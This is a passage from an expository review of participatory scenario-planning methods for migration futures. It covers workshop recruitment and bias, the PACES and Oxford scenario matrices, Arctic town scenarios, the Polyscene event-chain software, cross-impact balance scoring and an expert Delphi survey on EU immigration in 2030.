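Andersen and colleagues found three common ways of choosing participants. In a stakeholder analysis, the organisers list the relevant people through desk research. In snowball sampling, they ask the first people they find to suggest others, which is quick but tends to stay within one network. The third and most careful method sets criteria and quotas before choosing individuals. For example, the organisers of a migration workshop might decide that they need at least three employers, three local officials and four migrants, half of them women, before anyone suggests names.

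Organisers often recruit whoever is easiest to reach. Udovyk and M-Domènech recruited through Telegram and Facebook groups and organisations for Ukrainians abroad, and 18 of their 20 participants were women. They attribute this to the displaced population being mostly women, but women made up only 61 per cent of the Ukrainians under temporary protection in Spain. One of their scenarios depends partly on the stigma facing men who left during the war, and only two men could describe it from experience. All the participants lived in Valencia, so the workshop included nobody who had moved back to Ukraine and could describe returning.

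Affected people are often missing from scenario workshops altogether. Only five of the 30 projects that Andersen and colleagues reviewed reported including citizens, and some of those citizens were teachers, pastors or heads of campaign groups. A Swedish forestry project invited 70 people to a half-day workshop and 14 came. Many of the intended participants ran small businesses and could not spare much unpaid time for workshops. When they are absent, it is easy to write a scenario that leaves out their costs. Even those who attend may say little. In Slovakia, one project included members of a minority, about 95 per cent of whom had only a primary education, and one of them said that "they won't take our comments seriously anyway".

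Scenario workshops can also lack powerful participants. *Participatory scenario-planning in place-based social-ecological research* (2015) compared 23 local scenario projects around the world. In eight of them, powerful groups such as industry and large landowners were absent or poorly represented, which made the results less credible. Three projects lacked the least powerful groups. The real numbers may be higher, because the researchers were judging projects they had run themselves.

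The organisers can also dominate. Academics often run a project, act as experts in it and edit the final text, and Andersen and colleagues warn that they may influence the scenarios without realising it. In the first of FRA's five scenarios, FRA and the United Nations publish a "groundbreaking" report in 2032 on how EU cooperation averted disaster, and countries around the world change how they handle conflict. This is a likely example of such influence, because a group with no link to FRA would probably not have given it that role. Hamann, Hichert and Sitas warn in *Participatory scenario planning* that the exercise can entrench existing hierarchies and familiar stories about the future if organisers do not manage differences in power.

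A single workshop can be too short to collect enough material. The first Valencia workshop collected some early signs of change, but the researchers wanted more, so they opened a Telegram channel where participants added to the list for three months. Spreading the work over several meetings allows more time, but attendance can change. One European project had 57 people at its first workshop, 9 at its second and 20 at its third, and many people at the later workshops were revising ideas they had not helped to develop.

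### What the preparation costs

Organisers tend to report how much time this work takes rather than how much money. The 23 local projects lasted between two months and five years, with a median of 12 months, and held a median of three workshops. In 11 of them, the researchers said the method took a lot of money, time or energy. Vezzoli and colleagues name their funders, including Boeing and the Dutch foreign ministry, but not how much they gave.

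A workshop of 25 people lasting two and a half days takes more than 60 working days of participants' time, not counting travel. Vezzoli and colleagues found that people with demanding jobs in government and business were the most likely to be put off by the time required. For its later work on the Horn of Africa and the Pacific, the team held only one workshop per region and did more of the work through research with local partners.

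### The data participants see

The Oxford team reviewed research on the political, economic, cultural, demographic, technological and environmental causes of migration. For the workshops, they chose data to present on migration, fertility, life expectancy, the number of people aged 15 to 24, urbanisation, income, schooling, internet use and air travel. For trends that seemed fairly certain, they used the medium variant of population projections up to 2030.

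The fertility figures had the strongest effect. Many participants did not know that birth rates in North Africa and Turkey were falling fast, and the data led them to question whether these countries would keep sending large numbers of people abroad. The migration figures gave them reason to be careful about scenarios in which one recession makes a country's migrants leave. Labour migration to north-western Europe slowed after the oil crisis of 1973 and the financial crisis of 2008, but the mass return that some had predicted did not happen either time.

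Showing only the medium variant can make the projection look more certain than it is. The team could have added the high and low variants, or a time-series forecast of migration with its prediction interval, to show participants how wide a range of outcomes was consistent with past data.

FRA prepared its evidence through horizon scanning, a systematic search for trends, early signs of change and unlikely events that would have large effects. Its *Foresight workshop on horizon scanning for fundamental rights* describes plans for a separate workshop where selected experts from EU institutions, member states, universities and think tanks would check the preliminary results. Such a check can catch errors, but specialists may also remove the unusual suggestions that a scenario workshop needs.

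Judging how much material to provide is difficult. In nine of the 23 local projects, the researchers regretted the lack of numbers, statistical tests or models to support their analysis of trends. In four, they thought too much guidance from researchers had made the scenarios repetitive or less original.

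## Running the workshop, from past events to written narratives

The PACES workshop on migration between Africa and Europe took place in The Hague from 19 to 21 November 2025. According to the International Institute of Social Studies' *Exploring future migrations between Africa and Europe*, participants met under Chatham House rules, which let people repeat what they hear but not reveal who said it, so an official from a German federal office or the African Union could speculate about a collapsing alliance without being quoted by name.

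The facilitators, Simona Vezzoli and Ayla Bonfiglio, led the European and African groups through the same exercises. Each group looked at past migration, separated what it thought was fairly certain from what it did not know, chose two uncertainties and developed four scenarios for 2045.

### Starting with the past

Participants began by reconstructing what had driven migration in Europe and Africa so far. Vezzoli and colleagues, who used the same exercise in 2010, say it makes people aware of what they know and of two common biases, overconfidence and anchoring on one event that comes readily to mind. Someone who thinks first of the refugees who reached Europe in 2015 may see migration as a series of emergencies, until a colleague mentions decades of labour recruitment and family reunion.

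The past also shows roughly how much can change in twenty years. Since the 1950s, Europe has changed from the main source of the world's migrants to one of their main destinations. But events that transform migration, such as decolonisation after the Second World War, are rare, and Vezzoli and colleagues warn against treating every new crisis as transformative.

### Listing relative certainties

Next, each group listed its relative certainties, the trends it was fairly sure would continue. Population ageing in Europe is the standard example. Nearly everyone who will be 20 or older in 2045 had already been born when the workshop met, so the size of the older generations is fairly predictable.

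Bonfiglio and Vezzoli report that the European group listed falling fertility in Europe, Africa's young population, growing competition for economic power, exploitation of workers, technological progress, better health care and a more variable climate. The African group also listed population decline in destination countries and climate variability. It added economic growth and urbanisation in Africa, surveillance technology, water scarcity and a world with several centres of power.

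All four of a group's scenarios include these trends, so if one trend is wrong, all four contain the mistake. Some of the trends seem less certain than ageing. Bonfiglio and Vezzoli cite a forecast for the coming decade as support for the growth of African economies, but the scenarios cover two decades. The African group was confident that power would be spread among several countries, while the European group thought it might become concentrated in a few.

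### Listing uncertainties and exposing assumptions

A relative uncertainty is a factor that matters for migration but whose future course is unknown. Each group listed 15, mostly as pairs of opposite outcomes, such as a recovery or a further decline in international aid. The same subject can involve both a certainty and an uncertainty. For example, the African group was sure that water would become scarcer but unsure whether this would lead to more conflict.

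Facilitators also look for assumptions, which are beliefs that people hold without noticing. One common assumption is that poverty causes migration, but the poorest people often lack the money and contacts to leave. Another is that economic development reduces emigration. Vezzoli and colleagues point out that emigration usually rises as a poor country develops and falls only after the country passes a certain level of income and education. When a group notices an assumption, it checks the evidence and reclassifies the assumption as a certainty or an uncertainty.

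In 2010, the facilitators also asked participants to stop discussing how the EU could limit migration and to ask who moves, who stays and where future migrants might go. This helped participants question calling Morocco and Turkey "origin countries" when people also move there. At the PACES workshop, one participant came to think that migration between Africa and Europe might become more intertwined, in both directions, than expected. The exercise only works if someone in the room doubts an assumption, so participants are likely to miss the ones they all share.

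### Choosing the two axes

In the last exercise, each group chose the two uncertainties that were most important for migration and least predictable. A group needs both criteria because an important but predictable trend, like ageing, belongs in every scenario, while an unpredictable but minor factor can be treated as a detail. FoAM's *2x2 uncertainty*, a guide for practitioners, describes ranking all the factors on both criteria and keeping the top two or three.

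The European group chose the scale of war and access to essential services such as health care and education. The African group chose whether governments would become more democratic or more autocratic, and whether artificial intelligence (AI) would replace workers or complement them. Participants expected a country's form of government to shape its migration policy. They also thought AI could transform low- and mid-skilled work in Africa, where young people are the largest part of the population and already use AI to study and work.

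The two uncertainties also have to be reasonably independent. The African group had listed the protection of human rights as another uncertainty. If it had crossed that with democracy and autocracy, one quadrant would have required autocratic governments that strengthen human rights, a scenario that would be very hard to write convincingly.

The European group had a milder version of this problem because a global war makes it harder to provide services for everyone. Bonfiglio and Vezzoli value the combination because it makes readers ask how a global war and services for everyone could coexist. In that scenario, the fighting never reaches Europe. In the other global war scenario, services collapse and people flee from areas near the fighting inside the EU. The two scenarios differ in where the war takes place as well as in access to services, so a reader cannot tell how much of the difference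 in migration comes from services alone.

A scenario matrix crosses the two uncertainties, and each quadrant becomes one scenario. The PACES groups produced these eight:

| Group | Scenario | Conditions in 2045 | Migration |
|---|---|---|---|
| European | Shattered Dreams | Global war, services collapse | Europeans flee within and beyond the continent, and many migrants return home |
| European | Fearful Future, Fragile Future | Global war, services for all | Europe still attracts workers and refugees, and farm workers leave the dry south |
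| European | Stable Dissonance | Small conflicts, services for all | Europe recruits technicians and carers, and pensioners move to cheaper countries |
| European | Eroded Security, Fragile Peace | Small conflicts, services collapse | People move to the few areas with services, or leave for North Africa, the Middle East and the Americas |
| African | Digital Ubuntu | Democracy, AI complements workers | People move freely among Africa's democracies, and emigrants return |
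| African | Progress at a Price | Democracy, AI replaces workers | People move constantly within Africa, and skilled workers leave it |
| African | Digital Dark Ages | Autocracy, AI replaces workers | Many want to leave, but surveillance stops most of them |
| African | Algorithmic Big Men | Autocracy, AI complements workers | Governments send low-skilled workers abroad and keep skilled ones |

### From one quadrant to a migration pattern

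The scenario "Algorithmic Big Men" shows how a group gets from two axes to a migration outcome. In it, autocratic governments use surveillance technology, one of the group's certainties, to build registers of people's identities, movements and jobs. AI complements workers, so the governments still need labour, and they use AI to match people to tasks that machines cannot do. Shrinking populations, another of the group's certainties, leave Europe and parts of Asia short of workers.

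The governments can therefore trade in labour. They identify and train lower-skilled people and send them abroad to work in care, farming and construction, expecting aid, technology and political support in return. They keep engineers and scientists at home through incentives, surveillance and exit restrictions.

In "Digital Dark Ages", the governments are equally autocratic, but AI has replaced much of the workforce. They no longer need most of their workers and stop people from leaving mainly to keep control of them. The authorities use each person's "obedience score" to help identify anyone who might try to leave. The people who most want to go are also the poorest, which fits the evidence that the poorest often cannot migrate.

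Some parts of "Algorithmic Big Men" do not follow from its axes, so another group could have started with the same quadrant and left them out. In the scenario, African economies do so well that Europeans want to work there, and the EU stops its own citizens from leaving with border controls built to keep Africans out. Bonfiglio and Vezzoli do not explain how EU member states came to restrict their citizens' right to leave. The strong African economies also fit poorly with the African group's own list of certainties, in which African growth is too slow to close the gap with richer countries quickly.

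The narratives cover similar themes, including politics, the economy, regional relations, water and migration, so readers can compare how each theme develops across them. Conflict over water, for example, declines in "Digital Ubuntu", grows in "Progress at a Price" and "Digital Dark Ages", and is rarer than expected in "Algorithmic Big Men", where autocrats coordinate their dams. The participants supplied the core elements of the narratives, but Bonfiglio and Vezzoli wrote the published report, with comments from several colleagues. The two also describe working out the migration consequences of each theme, so the text probably contains a good deal of their own judgement.

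### Revising the first drafts

The Oxford team behind Global Migration Futures revised its scenarios for more than a year after the first workshop. The researchers reworked eight of the 16 drafts, along with the lists of certainties and uncertainties. They then showed the results to 50 people who had not taken part before, from universities, governments, companies, civil society and international organisations around the world. In an online survey, these people judged whether the scenarios were plausible and challenged their assumptions.

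A second workshop met in Cairo in May 2011, again with 25 participants. Some had been in The Hague, and the others were newcomers from North Africa and sub-Saharan Africa. They refined the scenarios and acted out how governments and other organisations might respond to them. They also agreed unanimously that four subjects needed more research: demography, technology, the environment and social changes such as xenophobia. That September, 11 specialists in these subjects met in the Azores to discuss the latest evidence, and the team drew on their discussion for the final version. About 20 people met in Oxford in 2012 to discuss environmental change.

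These rounds added evidence and people that the first workshop lacked. But the survey respondents received finished scenarios, so they were better placed to correct those than to suggest missing ones. Asking whether a story is plausible may also remove the strangest ideas, some of which might be useful.

While the team was revising between the workshops in The Hague and Cairo, uprisings brought down the governments of Tunisia and Egypt, two of the countries in the North African scenarios.

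### What two axes leave out

A matrix covers only a small part of what its authors consider uncertain. If each of the African group's 15 uncertainties had just two outcomes, they could combine in

$$2^{15} = 32{,}768$$

ways. The matrix fixes two of the uncertainties and leaves 13 open, so each quadrant contains 8,192 combinations, and its narrative describes one of them. Many of the others would be contradictory or nearly identical, and cross-impact analysis, which scores how strongly developments affect one another, can help to remove those. But thousands could remain.

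These omissions can mislead readers. Xenophobia rises in three of the four African scenarios, including both democratic ones, and falls only under the autocrats of "Algorithmic Big Men". This usefully challenges the idea that democracies are always more tolerant. But none of the four has Africa becoming both more democratic and more welcoming to migrants, although the group had listed both possibilities. A reader might conclude that the participants thought this combination unlikely, when they had simply written one story for each quadrant.

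Roth et al. (2024), in *n-factorial scenarios*, address the criticism that two-factor scenarios are simplistic by proposing a design that allows more factors. But each added factor with two possible outcomes doubles the number of scenarios, so three factors give eight and five give 32, which is more than most ministers will read.

*The Current state of scenario development* (2007) describes how consultants and organisations adopted the matrix as the default method for all their scenario work. It credits Pierre Wack with creating the matrix at Shell, but his first attempt at one had disappointed him.

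Planners interpret the matrix in different ways. *Re-thinking the 2X2 scenario method* contrasts two interpretations among planners of the same school. Van 't Klooster and van Asselt (2006), in *Practicing the Scenario-Axes Technique*, followed professional futurists at a Dutch planning institute for two years and found three: some used the axes as a backbone, some as a scaffold and some as a foundation. These differences can cause confusion, because a writer who sees the axes as a scaffold may drop them once the stories are finished, while a colleague who sees them as a backbone will expect every story to keep to them. Van 't Klooster and van Asselt did not find that the axes help people with different views agree on a common structure, although advocates often say they do.

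The main argument for the matrix is practical. Futuribles' *Scenario Building* lists speed, flexibility and suitability for diverse groups among its strengths, and says that planners often use it to check whether a policy would work in a range of conditions. The missing combinations matter less for that purpose, provided the four scenarios are different enough to expose a weak policy. If the EU planned to recruit care workers in Africa, for example, it would probably find few applicants in "Digital Ubuntu" and many in "Progress at a Price". In "Digital Dark Ages" it would face exit controls, and in "Algorithmic Big Men" it would have to bargain with governments that want something in return. An official could learn that the plan depends heavily on African governments without examining the other 32,764 combinations.

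### Familiar stories and early agreement

Scenario sets from different workshops often resemble each other. In 2010, the Oxford project's European scenarios combined EU integration or fragmentation with strong or weak economic growth. FRA's framework also had an axis for the EU's strength, and El Mekaui's scenarios included both closed and open borders. All of these sets contrast a cooperative world with a divided one. Both PACES groups also listed the EU's unity as an uncertainty.

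This may be because cooperation is among the most important unknowns. But the people who run these exercises also read the same research and use similar methods, and Vezzoli and Bonfiglio worked on both the Oxford project and PACES. Similar scenarios are easier to compare, but a new set adds little if it repeats the last one.

Recent news also influences the choice of axes, as the fighting in Ukraine and the Middle East did for the European group at PACES. The 2010 group met weeks after Greece's first bailout, which may explain why it chose the EU's future and economic growth as its axes. FoAM says that the two-by-two method tends to produce exaggerated versions of the present, but that these can shed light on the current situation.

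Groups can also settle on their axes too early. Once the African group had chosen democracy and AI, its 13 other uncertainties could appear only as details in stories about those two. Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi (2026), in *Polyscene*, argue that workshop participants are prone to tunnel vision, which draws them towards familiar futures, and to anchoring on the first assumption they meet. Scenario planning is supposed to reduce these biases, but they say the evidence for this is mixed. As a quick precaution, each group could draft four scenario titles for a second pair of axes before deciding which pair to develop.

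Scenarios can also be too cautious, and local workshops may overlook radical changes from outside. The PACES scenarios are fairly bold. "Shattered Dreams" includes martial law, failing electricity grids, returning diseases and Europeans who travel by bicycle because public transport keeps breaking down. It comes very close to the apocalyptic futures that the Oxford method rules out, but it is also an intensified version of what participants were reading in the news. A group can therefore write an extreme scenario and still miss a cause that nobody is discussing yet.

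### Discussing scenarios that researchers wrote

Some researchers write the scenarios themselves and use the workshop to discuss them. Strelkovskii, Budka and colleagues (2026) did this in *Multi-scale scenario building for community development*, which covers two Arctic port towns. A long series of workshops there would have been too expensive and would have tired out residents who had already helped with other research. Churchill, in northern Canada, has 870 people and a port that depends on a single railway. Kirkenes, in Norway, has about 3,500 people and is close to the Russian border.

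The researchers started from five existing scenarios of Arctic shipping in 2050 and dropped one that was not relevant to either town. They adapted the other four to the Canadian and Norwegian Arctic, then to each town, using interviews and fieldwork by anthropologists. They listed many factors, such as the main industry, the railway, the roads and the population, and chose a consistent combination for each scenario. This let them include far more factors than crossing two axes would, while still producing only four stories.

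The same global conditions could lead to different local futures. In a world of recession and extreme climate change, Churchill loses its railway, its port traffic and its polar bears, and most residents leave. Kirkenes also declines, but its army base grows because of tensions with Russia.

Local artists illustrated the stories. In 2023 the researchers held two workshops in each town, one for the public and one for people working in transport and related fields. Each workshop had 14 to 16 participants, who discussed every scenario for 15 minutes, then described or drew the future they wanted. The researchers also used a questionnaire to ask whether each scenario was possible by 2050. The table gives the percentage of respondents who answered "definitely" or "mostly".

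| Future | Churchill | Kirkenes |
|---|---|---|
| Mining and fossil fuels | 67 | 54 |
| Transport hub | 64 | 54 |
| Nature conservation | 29 | 38 |
| Decline, with a military presence | 10 | 25 |

Strelkovskii and colleagues attribute the low scores for decline, particularly in Churchill, to optimism bias, the tendency to expect better things for one's own community. They note that Churchill had already recovered from a flood that cut its railway in 2017, which may have made a complete collapse hard to believe. But the residents could also be right, and the ratings cannot show whether they are. The groups were also small, and 10 per cent of Churchill's respondents is about three people at most. The researchers also say that participants saw even the pessimistic scenarios as possible, but almost two-thirds of Churchill's respondents called the decline scenario barely possible or impossible.

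In Kirkenes, some participants objected to how the scenarios portrayed the Sami, the region's Indigenous people. Only the conservation scenario dealt explicitly with their right to herd reindeer, and several people said this reinforced a stereotype that Sami herders oppose development. The researchers had exaggerated the scenarios to start a discussion, and they found the criticism valuable. But if Sami residents had helped write the scenarios, they could have raised this problem much earlier.

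Prepared scenarios can cover more factors and include a decline that residents might not have written themselves. They also take much less of people's time. The public session in Churchill lasted an evening, while PACES took two and a half days. But participants who discuss four stories for an hour have less chance to examine their own assumptions or change the question. Residents influenced the content indirectly, because interviews informed the scenarios and local partners reviewed them, but this is closer to consulting people than to sharing control with them.

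### Using software to search for event chains

Abdelwahed and colleagues go further and replace narrative writing with a computer search. They argue that workshops consider few factors and are vulnerable to bias, and that organisers cannot repeat them whenever conditions change. Their program, Polyscene, lists the different outcomes a model can reach and gives one chain of events that leads to each.

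An analyst first writes down who the actors are, what they want, which events can happen, what each event requires and what it changes. The team's model of international conflict has six actors (China, Iran, Israel, Russia, Ukraine and the United States) and 65 types of event, such as threats, sanctions and strikes. Each pair of countries is neutral, tense, hostile or at war, and most events move a pair one step up or down that scale. A script sets the starting position from news reports.

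The program then searches for chains of events up to a fixed length, here five events. It rejects any chain that contradicts itself, leaves everything the analyst cares about unchanged, or ends in the outcome everybody expected. Each country's actions must serve its aims, respond to another country, or prepare for an action that does either. The program doesn't rank the remaining chains by probability, so it doesn't favor familiar futures over strange ones.

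Six countries form 15 pairs, each of which could be at war or at peace, so there are again 32,768 combinations. Starting from 1 January 2021, Polyscene could reach eight of these combinations in five events, and five pairs were at war in at least one of the eight. Three of those pairs exchanged direct attacks by the start of 2026: Russia and Ukraine, Iran and Israel, and Iran and the United States. The other two pairs, Iran and Ukraine, and Russia and the United States, did not fight directly, and neither did any of the ten pairs that were at peace in all eight combinations.

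Someone picking five of the 15 pairs at random would include all three of the right ones only about 2 per cent of the time. But many informed people could have named the same three, because Russia and Ukraine had been in conflict since 2014 and Iran's hostility towards Israel and the United States was obvious in 2021. The researchers also chose the six countries and wrote the rules after these wars had begun.

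The program was less successful at explaining how the wars would start. In its chain of events for Russia and Ukraine, Ukraine asks Iran for help against Russia, although the model had classified Iran as hostile to Ukraine. Russia then masses its forces and attacks, which did happen. But a diplomat who used the story to look for early signs of war would have been watching for an unlikely request to Iran.

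The team also modelled disruptions to shipping. For the Suez Canal, Polyscene found that container ships might divert to another route, as they did from December 2023 because of attacks in the Red Sea, though in its version the cause was a blocked canal. It did not find that European factories would have to stop production, as Tesla's and Volvo's did in January 2024. Abdelwahed and colleagues say longer chains of events could reach this outcome, but the program still found only three outcomes when they allowed seven events. For the Panama Canal, Polyscene missed Maersk's decision to move cargo across the country by rail because the model had no railway.

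Polyscene can only combine events that its builders include, so, like a workshop, it misses causes that nobody involved has thought of. It can help with what a matrix omits by searching combinations that a group has no time to discuss. Stakeholders could supply the events, and someone who knew about shipping in Panama might have mentioned the railway. The program is also easy to rerun. Once the model was ready, the conflict search took about eight seconds on a laptop, whereas the Oxford project took 15 months from its first workshop to its meeting of specialists.

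## Attaching numbers to the narratives

A workshop's narratives can help a housing ministry understand why immigration might rise, but the ministry also needs numbers to decide how many homes to plan for. In *Setting scenarios*, Potančoková, de Valk and colleagues report a review of 107 studies of future migration, of which 30 contained only narratives, 44 contained only numbers and 33 tried to combine the two. De Jong and Boissonneault point out in *Global Scenario Narratives* that the literature gives little guidance on how to incorporate a narrative into a projection.

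### Stories that set a model's inputs

In the story-and-simulation approach, a group writes narratives and modellers calculate what they imply. Joseph Alcamo, an environmental scientist, set it out in a 2008 book chapter, and energy and climate researchers use it widely. Göke, Weibezahn and von Hirschhausen (2021), in *A collective blueprint, not a crystal ball*, describe the usual steps for energy scenarios. A government agency, company or campaign group commissions a research team, and the two agree on storylines. They translate each storyline into numerical assumptions, such as fuel prices or electricity demand. The researchers then run their model and relate the results back to the story. If the two conflict, they can change the story and run the model again.

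Suppose workshop participants write a scenario in which a country admits few immigrants and its hospitals and care homes are fully staffed in 2045. The modeller starts with 10 million workers. Each year 150,000 people retire and 100,000 young people start work, and the modeller takes "few immigrants" to mean 20,000 new workers a year. The workforce then shrinks by 30,000 a year, or 600,000 over twenty years, and the participants have to explain who staffs the hospitals. They could raise immigration to 50,000, have people retire later or describe the machines that replace the missing workers. Both parts of the story sounded reasonable, so the participants might not have noticed the conflict without the calculation.

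The weak point is turning words into model inputs. If the modeller had taken "few immigrants" to mean 60,000 a year, the workforce would have grown slightly and nobody would have questioned the story. Ross and Ross (2026), in *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*, say that this step still depends heavily on the modeller's interpretation and can leave the inputs only loosely tied to the narrative.

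A complicated model can also hide how much its results depend on its inputs. Göke and colleagues recount a critique of the energy scenarios produced by IIASA, an international research institute near Vienna. One critic, who had worked there, found that simple calculations with a few key assumptions largely reproduced the model's results. Small changes to those assumptions also altered the results. Göke and colleagues therefore recommend open models that are no more complex than necessary, so that stakeholders can take part. In the workforce example, a nurse or an employer could challenge any of the yearly figures.

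In *Migration scenarios and their demographic impacts for the EU member states*, Yildiz, van Wissen and colleagues put numbers on migration scenarios for individual countries and calculated their effects on population size. Potančoková and colleagues simulated individual people in nearly every country in the EU and its close neighbours, with emigration rates that depend on age and place of birth. They then added surges of immigration of a size expected once a decade or twice a century, and varied how long the effect lasted.

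The model includes these surges as numbers, without specifying what caused them. The team chose this approach because it thinks wars and economic upheavals cannot easily be reduced to a set of causes. A planner can therefore learn from the model how a surge would affect the workforce, but still needs a narrative to know what might cause one.

### Scoring how developments affect one another

Cross-impact balance analysis is used before any modelling to decide which combinations of developments make sense together. The African group at PACES, for example, wrote stories for only four of thousands of possible combinations. Gordon and Hayward published early experiments with scoring the interactions between developments in 1968, and Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle set out the balance method in 2006. *Properties of Cross-Impact Balance Analysis* (2009) builds on both.

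Experts first list the developments that matter and define a few possible states for each, such as "open" or "restrictive" for immigration policy. For each pair of developments, they then score how strongly each state of one promotes or hinders each state of the other, usually from −3 to +3. The scores in the following table are invented for illustration. To keep the table small, each development has only two states and each column shows only one of them. The other state gets the same score with the sign reversed.

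| If Europe has... | Effect on "severe labour shortage" | Effect on "open policy" | Effect on "favourable opinion" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe labour shortage | – | +2 | +1 |
| Mild labour shortage | – | −1 | −1 |
| Open immigration policy | −1 | – | +2 |
| Restrictive immigration policy | +1 | – | −2 |
| Favourable public opinion | 0 | +3 | – |
| Hostile public opinion | 0 | −3 | – |

Three developments with two states each give eight combinations. To test a combination, the analyst adds up the scores each development receives from the other two and checks whether they favour its state in that combination.

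A severe labour shortage, an open immigration policy and favourable public opinion make a plausible story about a continent that needs workers, but the scores show that the combination is inconsistent. Policy receives +2 from the shortage and +3 from public opinion, so it should be open. Opinion receives +1 and +2, so it should be favourable. But the open policy gives "severe labour shortage" a score of −1, because immigrants fill the vacancies, so the shortage should be mild.

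A severe shortage, a restrictive policy and hostile opinion form a consistent combination. The restrictive policy gives the severe shortage +1. "Open policy" receives +2 from the shortage and −3 from hostile opinion, a total of −1, so the policy stays restrictive. "Favourable opinion" receives +1 and −2, so opinion stays hostile. The only other consistent combination is a mild shortage, an open policy and favourable opinion. A group that had crossed labour shortages with immigration policy would have written four scenarios, two of which contradict its own beliefs about causes.

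As a formula, the support for state $a$ of development $d$ is

$$S_d(a)=\sum_{k\neq d} I(s_k, a)$$

Here $s_k$ is the state of another development $k$ in the scenario, and $I(s_k, a)$ is the table's score for the effect of $s_k$ on $a$. A scenario is consistent if, for every development, no other state has more support than the one in the scenario.

The result depends on individual scores. If the experts changed the effect of hostile opinion on "open policy" from −3 to −1, the severe shortage would outweigh it. Policy would become open, and the scenario with closed borders would drop out, leaving only one scenario. Analysts can test how sensitive the result is by changing the scores slightly and seeing which scenarios remain.

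A combination that fails the test can still exist for a while. A country might have a mild shortage, a restrictive policy and hostile opinion this year, even though the scores imply that the shortage will become severe. An unstable combination could therefore be the one that occurs in the particular year a scenario covers. Ross and Ross also warn that a combination can pass the test and still be hard to turn into a believable story, because the scores only describe how one development affects another, not the combination as a whole.

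In the layout above, the African group's 15 uncertainties would need 420 scores, which would take seven hours at one minute each. Small projects therefore have time to score only short lists.

The method also produces no migration figures, so the experts have to attach a number to each state, for example 120,000 work permits a year under an open policy and 40,000 under a restrictive one. Because each state has one value, the figures stay flat for years and then jump. Unlike a simulation model, this step also does not check that the numbers are consistent with each other. Ross and Ross point out that in their own version, the energy demand of individual sectors may not add up to the national total unless someone corrects it afterwards.

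### Asking experts for a number under each scenario

Instead of using a model, researchers can ask experts what each scenario would mean for migration. The International Organization for Migration (IOM) and the Netherlands Interdisciplinary Demographic Institute (NIDI) did this on a large scale for immigration to the EU in 2030. *Assessing Immigration Scenarios for the European Union in 2030* (Acostamadiedo, Sohst et al., 2020) combined four scenarios with a two-round Delphi survey.

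The team based its scenarios on seven published studies instead of holding a workshop. It used the two uncertainties that came up most often in those studies: whether countries would cooperate or act alone, and whether poorer regions would catch up economically with Europe or fall further behind. *Estimating Future Migration Flows Under Social and Environmental Scenarios* (2022) compared seven scenario exercises, including this one, and found an economic factor in all but one.

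In October 2019, 17 experts tried out a draft of the survey and discussed it in Brussels. They included Bijak, his colleague Arkadiusz Wiśniowski and Bonfiglio. After their comments, the team added charts of past migration and required each respondent's likelihoods for the four scenarios to add up to 100 per cent.

The team then invited 1,656 migration specialists and encouraged them to pass the survey on. In the first round 178 people answered, and 145 of them also answered the second, in which each person saw their own earlier figures next to the group's mean and median. The analysis covers 110 respondents who had at least five years' experience and knew about migration to Europe. Two-thirds were academics.

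The table gives the average answers as percentage changes from the average of the previous ten years (2008 to 2017 for total immigration, 2009 to 2018 for the other flows).

| Scenario | Likelihood | All immigration | Labour | High-skilled | Asylum applications | Irregular crossings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poorer regions catch up, countries act alone | 28.5% | +21 | +39 | +134 | −5 | −38 |
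| Poorer regions catch up, countries cooperate | 19% | +38 | +92 | +208 | −3 | −53 |
| Gap widens, countries act alone | 27.5% | +25 | +30 | +93 | +26 | +22 |
| Gap widens, countries cooperate | 25% | +44 | +59 | +161 | +53 | +16 |

Experts linked cooperation with more legal migration, and economic catch-up in poorer regions with fewer irregular crossings and more labour migration. The expected rise in labour migration fits the evidence that emigration usually increases as a poor country develops.

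The increases look larger than they are because immigration had already risen during the comparison period. In the scenario that experts thought most likely, their average answer for total immigration was 2.35 million, 21 per cent above the average for that period. But this was roughly "no change" from the 2017 figure of 2.334 million, which was given in the survey question. Some experts may have started from that figure and adjusted it only a little.

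A reader can also weight the four estimated totals, which run from 2.35 to 2.79 million, by their likelihoods, which gives about 2.54 million immigrants in 2030. The writers of most scenario sets would object to combining scenarios into a single forecast. The average likelihoods were also close to 25 per cent each, except for the hopeful scenario in which countries cooperate and poorer regions catch up.

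The experts' estimates differed far more than the scenario averages did. Averaged across the scenarios, a quarter of the experts put total immigration at about 1.8 million or less, and another quarter put it at 3.1 million or more. That gap of 1.3 million is three times the difference between the highest and lowest scenario averages. A ministry using the survey would learn more about the range of expert opinion than about the effect of international cooperation.

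After seeing the group's answers, on average only 9 per cent of experts revised their estimate of a migration flow in the second round, although more than a fifth revised their likelihoods for the scenarios. Their average confidence in their own estimates was 43 out of 100 in the first round and 41 in the second. Scholars and practitioners gave similar answers, as did experts with long and short careers.

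The scenarios were meant to fix the context, so much of the remaining disagreement was probably about cause and effect. Acostamadiedo and colleagues give cooperation as an example. Governments that cooperate might sign agreements that let more workers move, or they might police their borders jointly and let in fewer. Two experts could read the same scenario, imagine opposite policies and both give reasonable answers. A fuller narrative could have removed some of this ambiguity, but the team had shortened the storylines to fit an online survey.

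### Whether context helped experts agree

Three of the original researchers, Sohst, Acostamadiedo and Tjaden (2023), returned to the data in *Reducing uncertainty in Delphi surveys* to find out whether giving experts more context had reduced their uncertainty. They expected the answers to be closer together for specific flows, such as asylum applications, than for total immigration, because they reasoned that an expert estimating the total has to make more unstated assumptions. They also expected scenarios with cooperation and economic catch-up to bring estimates of irregular migration closer together. In both cases, they expected the experts to be more confident.

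Because the flows differ in size, they compared the spread with a measure that does not depend on scale:

$$\frac{Q_3-Q_1}{Q_3+Q_1}$$

A quarter of the answers lie below $Q_1$ and a quarter lie above $Q_3$. For total immigration, the rounded quartiles are 1.8 and 3.1 million, so $(Q_3 - Q_1)/(Q_3 + Q_1)$ is 1.3 / 4.9, or about 27 per cent. The published value, calculated from the full data, is 25 per cent.

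The spread was 36 per cent for asylum applications and 43 per cent for irregular crossings, so experts agreed less about these flows than about the total. For labour and high-skilled migration, the spread was about the same as for the total. Confidence hardly varied between flows or scenarios. The only result in favour of context was for irregular crossings, where the spread fell to 33 per cent when experts assumed both cooperation and economic catch-up, mostly because of the economic assumption. Sohst and colleagues count this as partial support, but conclude that added context did not substantially reduce uncertainty.

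This is weaker evidence against scenarios than it may seem. Irregular crossings and asylum applications depend on wars and sudden changes in routes, so experts would probably disagree more about them than about total immigration, whatever the survey provided. The comparison mostly shows which flows are hard to predict. Every respondent also received the scenarios, the charts of past migration and the same four background assumptions about ageing, care work, climate and automation, so the data cannot show whether the scenarios reduced disagreement.

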